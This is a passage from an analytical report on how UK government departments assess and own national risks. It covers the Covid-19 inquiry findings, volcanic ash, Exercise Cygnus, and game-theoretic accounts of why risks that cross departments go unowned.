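The expert committee put its doubts in writing, but they were missing from the scenario the department based on its advice. This suggests that the problem lay in the drafting more than in pressure on the experts to agree. Groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts for the sake of agreement, may also have played a part. Hallett concluded that it had often undermined the advice ministers received.

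Hood's theory explains how departments defended themselves after the pandemic better than how they had chosen scenarios before it. At the inquiry, several departments and witnesses, including the UK health department and Hancock, described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and MERS, a related disease, had made another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale foreseeable. The black swan argument was a way of deflecting blame, whether or not those who made it believed it, but it is weak evidence of why officials had chosen the scenarios years earlier.

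Between 2008 and 2019 the UK-wide assessments also repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, developed by the health department, that nobody has been able to verify. When the inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The department may have wanted to look well prepared, or an official may have copied the sentence from the previous edition. Dunleavy would expect the only real plans to come from agencies, but agencies that control diseases would probably have such plans anyway.

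There is no direct evidence that health officials chose either scenario to protect a budget, avoid a duty or escape blame. Hallett held the department and the Secretariat jointly responsible for the absence of a coronavirus pandemic from the assessment, which she called a "fundamental error". That error need not have come from self-interest, and the evidence for routine and limited staff time as causes is stronger.

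### Icelandic ash

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash across Europe, and authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled roughly 100,000 flights. Icelandic volcanoes were in neither the 2008 register nor the 2010 edition, which came out shortly before the eruption.

Experts already knew that volcanic ash could endanger aircraft. Volcanoes in Iceland erupt every few years, and in 1982 ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet near Java, although the crew restarted them and landed. By 2010 the Met Office ran one of the world's volcanic ash advisory centres, which covered Iceland. But the knowledge was scattered. Geologists understood eruptions, the Met Office could forecast where the ash would go, and the transport department was responsible for aviation policy, so it was not obvious who should propose a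 risk that depended on all three.

A wish to avoid an unfunded duty could explain why transport officials left volcanic ash off the register. Listing it would have required them to plan for stranded travellers and angry airlines, for a hazard they could not prevent. But there is no direct evidence that they considered the risk and left it off for that reason.

Allison's theory needs fewer assumptions. Aviation already had a routine for ash, which was to keep aircraft out of it. This worked well as long as there was somewhere else to fly, so officials who relied on it had no failure to report. Nobody was specifically responsible for working out the cost if ash covered some of the world's busiest airspace for a week.

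Officials may also have thought that an existing entry covered ash, since closed airports look much like other disruption to transport. The 2016 and 2019 rules would have allowed them to leave ash out for that reason, but it is unclear whether anyone applied such a rule in 2008. They may also have simply overlooked it, because people listing disasters tend to start with the ones they remember, and ash had never disrupted British aviation on this scale.

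The government acted quickly after the 2010 eruption. Its 2012 register included both an ash-producing eruption and a gas-rich one like that of Laki in Iceland in 1783–84, which may have killed thousands of people in Britain. This speed suggests that no department strongly objected to owning the risk. But the 2010 eruption had also changed the incentives, because afterwards a department could expect more blame for omitting ash than for including it. In the 2020 risk matrix, reproduced by the Royal Academy of Engineering, officials rated volcanic eruptions at the middle of five levels of impact.

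The omission therefore suggests a gap in the procedure, which relied on one department to combine knowledge that several organisations held. It is only weak evidence for any theory of departmental self-interest. The Met Office is now responsible for identifying the risk, which partly closes the gap.

### What reviewers found, and what officials changed

Hallett found five major flaws in the assessment of risk before Covid-19. Officials relied too much on the single scenario of pandemic influenza. They planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. They gave too little thought to how one emergency, or the response to it, can cause others. They failed to appreciate long-term risks and the range of people who might be vulnerable. They did not connect the assessment closely enough with the plan for dealing with the risk, so they overlooked the skills and equipment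 a response would need. The Secretariat, which ran the process, was partly responsible for these failings, but much of the responsibility for the first two lies with the health department, which designed the disease scenarios.

The department's choices also shaped risk assessment in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scottish officials produced a risk assessment in 2018 largely by putting Scottish population figures into the UK scenarios. The Welsh Government had no national register of its own and relied on the UK's, and Northern Ireland followed the same approach. None of the three had made an independent assessment, which might have exposed the weakness of the coronavirus scenario.

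Senior scientists had noticed some of the flaws. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only "variably" for decisions about prevention. He raised the matter with Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 a board that oversaw the new method called supporting decisions about prevention an admirable aim, but did not want this aim to make the document less agile. In July 2019, months before the pandemic, Walport's successor, Vallance, warned Hammond that the method did not capture links between risks well enough, and she agreed that this needed exploring.

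Walport and Vallance had as much access and authority as any scientist in government, but their objections had little effect before 2020. Their experience casts doubt on how much protection expert challenge provides when the people who receive the advice do not have to act on it.

The Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021 to carry out what became the fullest technical examination of the 2019 method. For this review, which the UK Government called "semi-independent", the Academy consulted more than 130 people in lead departments, local forums and other public bodies. It confirmed that departments wrote the scenarios and assessed the non-malicious risks themselves, and warned that a single scenario can hide the total risk from its many possible variants. The Academy also wanted departments to state openly any countermeasures they had assumed, which would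 have shown the difference between the two disease scenarios.

Some owners may not have understood what their scenarios were for. The reviewers could not tell how fully the Secretariat had explained the method's assumptions to owners, for example that preparing for the worst case would also prepare the country for milder versions. A department can therefore distort a scenario without meaning to. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using several scenarios for each risk, putting less emphasis on likelihood, finding better ways to identify emerging risks, and involving outside experts throughout to reduce groupthink. Its account of the method does not examine whether departments shade their scenarios to suit themselves.

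The government adopted many of the recommendations. According to the Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest*, the revised method uses more than one scenario for some risks and in some cases looks five years ahead instead of two. In the 2022 assessment, a more general pandemic scenario replaced the influenza one. In 2024, Hallett welcomed the change but thought the improvements were still a work in progress.

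The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the government's public health agency for England, now writes its own scenarios, which are more detailed than those in the national register. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) includes a novel coronavirus scenario, according to Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*. This work provides a useful check on any single pandemic scenario, and was possible because England has a specialist public health agency. Many other risks have no equivalent body to write alternative scenarios.

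New entries in the national register still tend to follow events. The UK Government's 2026 guide links the new risk of "digital resilience failure" to the global IT outage of July 2024, and a new entry on cyber attacks against water infrastructure to reported attacks on that industry. Officials also revised their assessment of a national power outage after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from disasters is sensible, and they supply the evidence that the entry criteria demand, but no such evidence exists for a danger that has never happened anywhere.

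## Why risks that cross departments go unowned

A risk that threatens many departments can go without an owner even when all of them know about it and want someone to deal with it. Economists and political scientists have studied the same difficulty in other groups, including ministries. Most of their explanations require only that each department care more about its own responsibilities than about everyone else's, and don't depend on bad faith or incompetence.

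### Dividing a large harm into small shares

Suppose a risk has an expected harm of 120 units across government. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so this might be a 1 percent chance of losing 12,000 units. Any department could remove the risk by sponsoring it, which means putting it forward, writing its scenario and preparing for it, at a cost of 10 units. The government as a whole would be 110 units better off. But if the harm falls evenly on 15 departments, each expects to lose only 8 units. No department sponsors the risk, because it would spend 10 units to save itself 8.

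This result depends on the losses being spread evenly. If one department stood to lose 30 of the 120, it would sponsor the risk in its own interest, and the other 14 would benefit without contributing. One department may also be able to act with less effort than the rest. The environment department already oversees flood defences, for example, so owning flood risk adds relatively little to its work. Many cross-cutting risks have owners for reasons like these. The risks most likely to be neglected are those that slightly harm every department's work but aren't central to any one department.

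The 15 departments could also share the cost. If each contributed 1 unit, they would raise more than enough, and each would save 8. The Coase theorem implies that they would reach such an agreement if everyone had complete information and negotiating cost nothing. In practice, each department does better if the others pay, so it has a reason to understate what it stands to lose. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members collectively need.

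Divided stakes can also lead departments to create risks. *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023), a guide from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, warns that efficiencies in one area can inadvertently increase costs or risks in another. For example, a department that closes a half-empty warehouse keeps all the savings but bears only part of the harm if the country later needs the stock.

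Real departments do not have such figures, and their ministers share responsibility for the government's whole record. A conscientious secretary of state might well spend 10 to save colleagues 112. The example shows that a risk can be neglected without anyone behaving badly, but not how often risks are neglected for this reason.

### Waiting for a volunteer

Even if every department would gain by acting alone, each may wait for another to do it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One call from any driver is enough to report it, but each driver may assume somebody else has already called.

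The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, turned this situation into a game. Each of the n members of a group receives a benefit b if at least one of them does a job that lowers the volunteer's own payoff by c, where c is less than b. A member should do the job only if they expect nobody else to do it. In most social traps, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each player instead has one choice that is best whatever the others do.

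If the members are identical, choose at the same moment and cannot talk to one another, the natural solution is for each to volunteer with some probability. A member who volunteers is certain to gain b − c. A member who declines gains b unless the other n − 1 members all decline too. The two options must be equally attractive, or everyone would choose the better one, so the chance that all the others decline must be c/b. Each member therefore declines with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody volunteers is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

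If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, each member of a pair declines 20 percent of the time, and both decline 4 percent of the time. In a group of ten, each member declines about 84 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 17 percent. Adding members makes each one more reluctant, which outweighs the larger number of potential volunteers. Each member's expected gain is only b − c, which it could have had for certain by doing the job itself.

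In this formula, each member's benefit stays the same however large the group is. In the example of divided stakes, each department also has less to lose as more departments are added, which makes the problem much worse. The table compares the two cases.

| Number of departments | Chance that nobody acts, if each would gain five times the cost | Each department's share of a harm of 120 | Chance that nobody acts, if acting costs 10 |
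|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 60 | 3% |
| 4 | 12% | 30 | 23% |
| 6 | 14% | 20 | 44% |
| 8 | 16% | 15 | 63% |
| 10 | 17% | 12 | 82% |
| 15 | 18% | 8 | 100% |

With ten departments, each would still gain by sponsoring the risk, but most of the time none would.

These percentages are not estimates for any real government. Real departments differ in size and in what they have to lose, meet regularly, and can see what others have proposed. If they chose in turn, the last would act, because it would know that no other department was left to do so. But the search for new risks has no last turn, because the assessment will always be updated again.

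The formula also implies that the more damage inaction would do, the more likely it is that somebody acts. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, which applies the game to evolution, states the same conclusion. This is some reassurance about catastrophic risks, but only if the department counts the damage in its own calculation. An unlikely catastrophe may have a small expected harm in any one year, and a minister who expects to change jobs within two years may count even less of it.

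Laboratory experiments give the theory mixed support. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as Diekmann's solution predicts. But groups without any volunteer became rarer as group size increased, contrary to the prediction. Adding some randomness to people's choices in the model could explain this. In a large group, a few people who volunteer when the theory predicts they won't are enough to complete the task.

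Some people also like to be the one who helps. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, all but one member of a group received a $10 bonus. Any of them could give up a small sum so that the one left out would get most of a bonus too, and only the first to volunteer had to pay. Between 15 and 36 percent of subjects, depending on the conditions, behaved as if they preferred to do the good deed themselves. The experimenters concluded that there are enough such people to overcome the problem, unless the task needs widespread participation.

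This is encouraging for nominating risks, because one department can put a risk forward, and sometimes one determined official may be enough to persuade it. But when the cost of helping rose from $1 to $4, the share of willing helpers fell from 36 to 19 percent in sessions where the experimenters named the donors, and from 22 to 15 percent in anonymous ones. The higher cost also roughly doubled the share who would not help even if nobody else could. Sponsoring a catastrophic risk demands far more of an official than giving up $4, and it also commits the time of colleagues who did not volunteer.

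### What naming an owner solves

Diekmann's game has simpler solutions if the players can tell one another apart. In each, one particular member does the job and the others don't. Nobody has a reason to change, because the volunteer knows the job won't get done otherwise, and the others know it will get done without them.

When the Cabinet Office designates a lead department for a listed risk, it picks one of these solutions and announces it, so departments no longer have to guess whether another will act. This is a real advantage of the lead-department model, and it takes little effort to achieve.

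Naming a lead department does not increase its stake in the risk. In the example with 15 departments, a named lead would still spend 10 to save itself 8. The duty becomes worth performing only if the minister faces a further penalty for neglecting it, such as hard questions in Parliament or blame after a disaster. A penalty equivalent to just over 2 would be enough here, but only if somebody would notice the neglect. The National Audit Office advises that government needs to be clear about who is accountable for risks that organisations share.

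The original problem remains for any risk that is not on the list. Departments must look for new risks in their own areas, which helps when a danger plainly belongs to one of them. If it could belong to several, or to none, each can reasonably assume that another is better placed to raise it. The department that raises it first is also an obvious candidate to become its owner, which may mean years of work. A department that stays silent usually faces no consequences unless the emergency happens.

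The Cabinet Office could reduce the burden of reporting a danger (c in Diekmann's terms) by letting a department report it without any presumption that the department will have to deal with it. The risk would still need an owner, but officials would at least know that it existed.

### When other departments stand down

When one member of a group does the job, everybody else does nothing. That is harmless for a broken traffic signal, but dangerous for an emergency that needs many departments to prepare, because the others may stop preparing once there is a lead department.

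Ed de Minckwitz, the former chief of staff who described this habit to the National Resilience Committee in July 2026, called it an "abrogation". He wanted each department to understand how other departments' risks would affect it and what it would have to do in response. He also said that a department should not suddenly find itself running the national response to a catastrophe, as had happened in the pandemic. A lead department has to improvise more of that response if the others have not prepared.

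The environment department, for example, might prepare well for a drought without knowing which prisons, hospitals and schools could stay open for a week on tankers and bottled water. If the departments responsible for those buildings have never checked, the country could be unprepared even if the environment department's own plan is excellent.

There is some experimental evidence for the underlying behaviour. Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that between 15 and 38 percent of their subjects were willing to help if nobody else would, but preferred to leave it to someone else. Such people are useful as a last resort, but they are also the ones who would relax if told that somebody else had the job.

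De Minckwitz suggested that businesses, too, had come to leave some of their responsibility for resilience to the state, and linked this to the Covid-19 bailouts.

Testing the claim properly would require comparing a department's preparations before and after another department became the lead. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the supporting departments stopped preparing or had never done much. Both explanations fit what de Minckwitz described, but they call for different remedies. Clearer instructions might be enough for departments that stopped preparing, while those that had never done much may lack the money or the interest.

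### Checking for objections instead of looking for the best plan

Departments usually consult one another at least to some extent, by circulating proposals, commenting on drafts and sitting on joint committees. Whether this fills the gaps between their responsibilities depends on what they are trying to achieve when they consult.

In 1975, the social scientists Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf published a study of policy making in the German federal ministries. Ministries usually designed a proposal so that no other ministry would object, because the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries were in open dispute. Mayntz and Scharpf called this negative coordination. It protects each ministry from harm, but nobody asks what the ministries could achieve together. In positive coordination, ministries look for the best joint plan. Mayntz and Scharpf considered this the most desirable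 form of coordination and the most difficult. Some interdepartmental task forces attempted it, but their members also had to defend their own ministries' territory.

Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, show how quickly the chance of agreeing on a change falls as more departments hold a veto. If options are scattered at random and the departments' interests are unrelated, a proposal that suits one department has a 1 in 2 chance of suiting a second. With n departments, the chance that none objects is 1 in 2^(n−1), which is 1 in 16 for five departments and 1 in 16,384 for fifteen. Real departments serve the same government and agree far more often, but each additional veto still reduces the number of plans that can pass.

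They also simulated the process on a computer, with random gains and losses and two options for each player. When they began from a randomly chosen situation, negative coordination achieved an average normalised gain of 0.13 with four players, 0.02 with eight, and nothing measurable with twelve. When they began from the worst possible situation, the gains were 0.51, 0.35 and 0.02. These gains were larger because a player with little to lose has little reason to block a change.

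Before a disaster, conditions are tolerable and most departments have something to protect, so a proposal to move money or staff towards prevention is likely to hurt at least one of them. Agreement is much easier to reach after a disaster. Scharpf and Mohr also note that under pure negative coordination, a policy that outside events have made worse will stay in place as long as anyone would lose from changing it. A government that works this way will tend to adapt late to a new danger, even one that most of its departments recognise.

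Another weakness of negative coordination is that it relies on departments to object to proposals that harm their own areas. If a proposal worsens a risk that no department owns, it may be no department's job to object.

### Ministers who went their own way

The British system has sometimes failed in nearly the opposite way. Baroness Neville-Jones told the National Resilience Committee that she remembered lead ministers abandoning what departments had agreed. This often embarrassed the prime minister, she said, who had been briefed on one policy and then discovered another.

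In the German ministries that Mayntz and Scharpf studied, a department with an objection could usually stop a proposal. In Neville-Jones's account, the other departments took part in the discussion but still lost, because they could not hold the lead minister to what had been agreed. Giving one department the lead avoids deadlock, but it can let that department shift burdens onto the others. Similarly, in Scharpf and Mohr's simulations, when a single player could impose its preferred outcome, the group often ended up worse off than before.

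Her other example was MI5's warning about terrorism, which came to nothing partly because Britain lacked the machinery to deal with it. She linked this to lead departments' failure to cover a subject as a whole, and said the extensive machinery Britain has now grew out of that experience.

If her recollection is right, MI5 noticed the danger and reported it to the most powerful person in government, but there was no body that could turn the warning into work for several departments. An official can therefore succeed in raising a risk without changing anything. But she said the lack of such a body was part of the reason for the inaction, and she did not give the other reasons. Ministers may have doubted the warning, or had more urgent problems.

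Departments can also fail to agree once an emergency has begun. In March 2000, after severe floods struck Mozambique, the opposition MP Christopher Chope said during ministerial questions in the Commons that two departments had spent two days arguing (Hansard, 2000). He said the episode exposed the "myth" of joined-up government. The charge was partisan, but the government had itself commissioned a report, *Wiring it up*, on accountability and incentives for work that crosses departments. The minister, Mo Mowlam, replied that the government was acting on the report.

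### Planning in small groups

Departments may not need a single authority over them to cooperate. Scharpf and Mohr also simulated a mixed arrangement, in which a few players looked for their best joint plan, checked it with everyone else, and compensated those who would lose by it. With eight players and three options each, groups of only two or three achieved between two thirds and three quarters of the greatest possible gain. Larger groups did better, but the number of steps they needed to reach agreement grew exponentially with group size.

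For a national risk, this suggests that a few departments with the largest stakes should write the plan together, and that they need some way to compensate the others. A meeting of all 15 might take too long to settle anything. Scharpf and Mohr themselves caution that games with random payoffs are far removed from real policy making. The simulation also counts only the players' interests. If nobody in a small group argues for preparing for an unlikely catastrophe, the group can quickly agree on a plan that leaves it out.

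Scharpf (1993) argues in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* that positive coordination becomes possible in more cases when negotiations take place inside a hierarchy or an established network of cooperation. The National Security Council, chaired by the prime minister, relies on such a hierarchy. Neville-Jones thought the council had improved matters but did not work perfectly.

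### The case for overlapping responsibilities

There is a respectable argument that having several departments concerned with the same risk improves safety, although so far it has looked like a source of trouble. The American political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing in which the pilot could compensate for a faulty rudder with other features of the plane. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable because it is redundant, meaning that it has more than one way to do the same essential job.

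Landau thought that public administrators had learned the wrong lesson from efficiency. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a discussion of American military procurement, describes budget reformers who saw that the Navy and the Air Force were each building a fighter aircraft and wanted a single best design. A single design saves money if it is good, but leaves nothing to fall back on if it is bad. Landau also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

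Suppose three departments search for risks independently, and each misses 30 percent of the important ones. Together they will miss only 2.7 percent. To do as well alone, one department would have to cut its error rate by more than 90 percent, which is probably much harder than asking two more departments to look.

But the searches have to be independent, and departments have to keep searching even when they know others are too. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, observes that earlier work on redundancy took agencies' behaviour as given and so left out competition and collective action problems. In his model, agencies choose how much effort to make and may have different goals from the politician who gave them the task. Unlike an aircraft's backup system, a department might do less because another is already doing the job. If two departments each rely on the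 other and their miss rates rise from 30 to 60 percent, together they will miss 36 percent of risks, more than the 30 percent that one department would miss working alone.

Foarta (2022) argues in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* that overlap can also serve voters, because they can hold politicians to account more easily when several agencies of different capacity carry out the same policy. This argument concerns existing programmes and is harder to apply to a danger that no programme covers.

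The theories of redundancy and of the volunteer's dilemma conflict less than they seem to, because every backup in Landau's airliner is built to do its job, whereas the players in Diekmann's game may act but don't have to. Overlap is therefore most useful when at least two bodies have a definite duty to search for a risk and the staff to do it, and one minister still answers for the result. It is much less useful when several departments merely have an interest in the subject.

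The benefit of separate risk assessments is also lost when one government copies another's. Before Covid-19, the devolved governments relied on the UK's coronavirus scenario and so repeated its error.

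## Covid-19: a listed risk whose wider effects were not planned for

Covid-19 tested the lead-department model. The British government had ranked a pandemic in its top tier of security risks for a decade, as the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning pointed out, and the health department was the named owner. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was among the best-prepared countries, according to Hallett. The UK government has since accepted that the country was less prepared than it should have been.

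The government had no detailed plans for closing schools across the country or for supporting the incomes of people who could not work. In *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the National Audit Office put the lifetime cost of the pandemic measures announced by July 2021 at £370 billion.

### What the health department was responsible for

According to the National Audit Office, before 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care had to plan for a pandemic's effects on health and social care, and every other department had to plan for serious effects in its own area. A department was therefore formally responsible for nearly every consequence, but by 2019 no minister was responsible for making sure that all these plans existed and fitted together.

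The health department had considerable resources of its own. Its agency Public Health England watched for outbreaks, traced the contacts of infected people and managed the stockpile for an influenza pandemic. NHS England had to make sure the health service was ready. In 2007 the department also set up a programme to prepare health and social care in England for pandemic influenza. The programme's board included officials from the Cabinet Office and, later, from Public Health England and NHS England.

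A severe pandemic would disrupt many services that ministers other than the health secretary were responsible for. The education department was responsible for schools, the Home Office for the border, and the justice ministry for courts and prisons. The Treasury and the departments that handle taxes and benefits controlled income support. The health secretary could only ask these departments to prepare. Responsibility for social care was more divided. The health department made national policy for England, councils arranged most publicly funded care, private companies provided much of it, and the housing and local government ministry dealt with the councils' finances.

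Officials tried to bring this work together in the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which began in March 2017. The health department and the Cabinet Office jointly chaired it, and it involved 14 departments and the devolved governments. Hallett found that its work overlapped with the health department's older programme.

Under David Cameron, a ministerial subcommittee of the National Security Council oversaw preparations for all the main risks, including pandemic influenza. Sir Oliver Letwin, the cabinet minister in charge of it, was "in many ways, the Resilience Minister". The subcommittee last met in February 2017, and the government formally removed it in July 2019. Katharine Hammond of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat said that ministers could have reconvened it, but accepted that it had in effect been abolished. When Covid-19 arrived a few months after the removal, no group of ministers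 was overseeing preparations across government.

### What the other departments had planned

The National Audit Office examined the top-level risk registers that the 17 main departments kept in the second half of 2019. Only the health department had a specific entry for a pandemic or infectious disease. Five others, including the Cabinet Office and the transport department, listed a broader risk, such as a natural hazard or a disruption to business, that would cover one. The remaining 11 listed neither. They included education, justice, housing and local government, the Home Office and the Treasury, which between them were responsible for schools, courts, councils, the border and much of the economic response.

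These figures overstate the neglect. All 11 had listed at least one likely consequence of a pandemic, such as staff sickness or a shortage of money. A department could also prepare for a pandemic without ranking it among its main risks, so the registers are better evidence of what senior managers worried about than of how much planning their staff had done. The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the 11, had rehearsed an influenza pandemic with its executive team in 2018 and had lists of measures for when 10, 25 or 50 percent of its staff were absent.

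The 2019 National Security Risk Assessment warned departments that an influenza-type pandemic could disrupt education, finance, food, energy, transport and communications, but the auditors found no detailed plans for four large parts of the eventual response. "Shielding" means that people at high medical risk stay at home and avoid contact with others.

| Missing plan | What the government had when Covid-19 arrived |
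|---|---|
| Finding and supporting people who needed to shield | No way to search all patient records quickly for those at risk |
| Supporting employment | Plans for financial rescues after the 2007–09 crisis, draft work on wage subsidies, and examples from countries such as Germany |
| Supporting councils' finances | A test of how the ministry would respond to an economic shock, but a smaller one than the pandemic caused |
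| Dealing with mass disruption to schooling | An emergency team designed for local events such as floods |

The lack of a plan mattered more in some areas than in others. The Treasury announced a wage-support scheme on 20 March 2020, three days before the government ordered people to stay at home. It could adapt earlier financial work and borrow quickly. Months of home teaching for millions of children are harder to improvise, because families need equipment and teachers need materials and training.

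The lack of planning for school closures also shows how little one department's work could affect another's. Official pandemic guidance from 2011 and 2012 described widespread school closures as unlikely except in a very severe pandemic. In 2014 a health department review concluded that closures were a reasonable measure to consider, and warned that they might hurt disadvantaged families most. Education officials had no detailed plan for mass closures in 2020.

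Many departments were also unready to keep their own offices running. In February and March 2020 a cross-government group reviewed 76 pandemic continuity plans from departments and other public bodies. It judged that 82 percent could not meet the demands of any incident. The same proportion had no evidence of a test in the previous year, 41 percent had no measures for the loss of suppliers, and 37 percent had no procedures for monitoring staff absence. The reviewers set a fairly demanding standard, with 40 criteria, and failed any plan that earned 60 percent of the marks or less. But the National Audit Office reached similar conclusions from a separate sample of 15 plans.

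A continuity plan covers how a department will keep working. It need not cover what the department will do for the public, so even perfect plans would have left the schools gap open. Four departments later revised their plans with the group's help and received higher scores, which suggests that at least some of the weaknesses were easy to fix on paper.

### Exercise Cygnus

The government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from the health department, 12 other departments, the devolved governments, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. The aim was "to test systems to the extreme", according to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020).

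The exercise report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), describes a scenario set in the seventh week of the pandemic. Up to half the population would be affected, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people could die. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived. Participants worked from their usual offices where possible, contacted one another by telephone and email, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR. The health secretary chaired one, and the minister for the Cabinet Office chaired another.

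The organisers did not design Cygnus to cover other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission, as a minister acknowledged in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). Participants therefore practised coping with a very large number of sick people, but did not have to work out how the country would function if the government closed schools and businesses to prevent infection. Cygnus also left out general practice and other primary care, for which NHS England sponsored a separate exercise, Exercise Pica, in September 2018, according to a report published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

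Even within these limits, Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. It found evidence of "silo planning" between and within organisations, and nobody had an overview of all the plans. Some plans and organisations named in the 2011 national strategy no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plans and relied on what staff remembered from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. One participant said the exercise had shown people outside the health service that pandemic influenza was "everyone's problem".

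Several of the lessons concerned problems that no single department could solve. The health service proposed to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that the care system could look after them. The plan depended on care homes and councils that might also be short of staff. Local officials also wanted national guidance on storing and transporting bodies. In one area, each council had its own plan for a large number of deaths, but the area as a whole had none.

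Departments made different assumptions about how many staff would be absent. The organisers asked them to plan for about 30 to 35 percent at any one time. Health service representatives thought it could reach 40 percent because many of their staff had caring responsibilities. The Department for Work and Pensions used 50 percent. Hospital staffing depended partly on whether nurses' children could go to school, so the health and education departments needed to plan from the same assumptions.

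The exercise also showed that ministers might need to relax many legal restrictions at once, and that every department would have to help identify them. The devolved governments felt left out of important decisions, including one to release a stockpile of antiviral medicine.

The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took up much of this. It drafted a framework for managing excess deaths, a communications strategy and a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which later formed the basis of the Coronavirus Act. It also produced a plan to increase capacity in adult social care, while the Civil Contingencies Secretariat worked with essential industries on staff absence. This was useful work across departmental boundaries, done under the lead-department model.

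The government said in October 2020 that it had accepted all 22 of the report's recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament. But the National Audit Office found that many departments' continuity plans still had no arrangements for large-scale home working in 2020, even though Cygnus had raised the question of whether staff could work from home, especially those who used secure computer systems. In 2007 the Winter Willow exercise, with more than 5,000 participants, had shown that organisations needed to coordinate their continuity plans with those of their partners. Thirteen years later, only 9 of the 76 plans mostly or fully dealt with the loss of suppliers or delivery partners.

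The exercise was about coping with illness, and so was the board's work programme that resulted from it, even though 14 departments took part. The auditors' list of the board's results includes nothing on prolonged school closures, wage support or shielding, which the exercise had also left out.

### The Inquiry's case against a lead department

The health department had led the preparations for a pandemic, but once Covid-19 took hold, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office took charge of coordinating the whole response.

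Hallett argued that this was a predictable result of giving each risk to a single department, even a risk that could overwhelm the entire system. She agreed with Letwin, who told her that one department cannot "own" such a risk. Preparing the whole government is too much work for a ministry that also has to run everyday services. A pandemic also crosses the UK's internal borders, so whoever leads must be able to coordinate with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

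Hallett's most persuasive argument is that a health secretary cannot settle disputes between departments whose aims conflict, however good the health department's plans are. If the health department wanted facilities at the border to screen or isolate travellers, the Home Office would have to build them, and the departments for trade and foreign affairs might reasonably object. If the best way to control a disease was to pay people to stay at home, the Treasury would have reasonable concerns about the cost. Hallett concluded that the lead-department model was "fundamentally unsuited" to preparing for whole-system emergencies, and that the Cabinet Office should lead on these instead.

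An official review of crisis capabilities had already found in February 2022 that the lead-department model could stall in new kinds of crisis that did not fit neatly within one department. It said that "at times departments are reluctant to take responsibility", and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. Official evidence of departments avoiding responsibility is rare, but this finding applies more directly to risks without an obvious lead department than to pandemics, which had had an accepted one for years.

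Hallett's two examples of disputes are hypothetical, and evidence from one of her witnesses suggests that nobody had proposed the measures in question. Emma Reed, the health department's director of emergency preparedness, said that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her and that she was not aware of any conversations about closing the border. The Home Office and the Treasury are therefore unlikely to have blocked such measures. If the Cabinet Office had been in charge, it would have been better placed to overcome objections from other departments, but someone would still have had to propose the measures.

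### How much did ownership matter?

Divided ownership better explains why the gaps between departments lasted than how they arose. Several arose from the choice of influenza as the main scenario. The 2011 strategy estimated that an influenza pandemic would cost £28 billion if it kept half the workforce at home for a week and a half each. The 2019 assessment projected that 20 percent of people would be off work in the peak weeks. On those assumptions, the Treasury had little reason to design months of wage support for businesses that the government had closed. The education department could point to national guidance that described widespread school closures as unlikely. A more powerful owner planning for the same scenario might well have left both gaps.

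Planning for influenza does little to explain the inadequate continuity plans, though, because influenza would also have kept staff at home and interrupted supplies, and officials had expected both for years. Weak checks across government better explain why the plans were inadequate. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not formally audit departments. It told the National Audit Office that it pressed departments when it thought they were neglecting a risk, but this evidently did not produce many adequate plans. Independent inspection might have exposed these faults without changing which department owned each risk.

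Some of the most serious failures were in areas the health department did control. Shielding depended on its patient data, and contact tracing depended on its own agency, Public Health England. Duncan Selbie, who ran the agency, told the Inquiry that it was well prepared for the work the department had commissioned, but not for a pandemic of this scale. He had an obvious interest in drawing that distinction, but events support the second part of his claim. On 16 March 2020 the agency stopped tracing the contacts of all cases in the community because there were too many infections. The department was clearly responsible for tracing and did not need the Home Office or the Treasury to agree before it asked how tracing might be expanded, but it did not prepare well enough.

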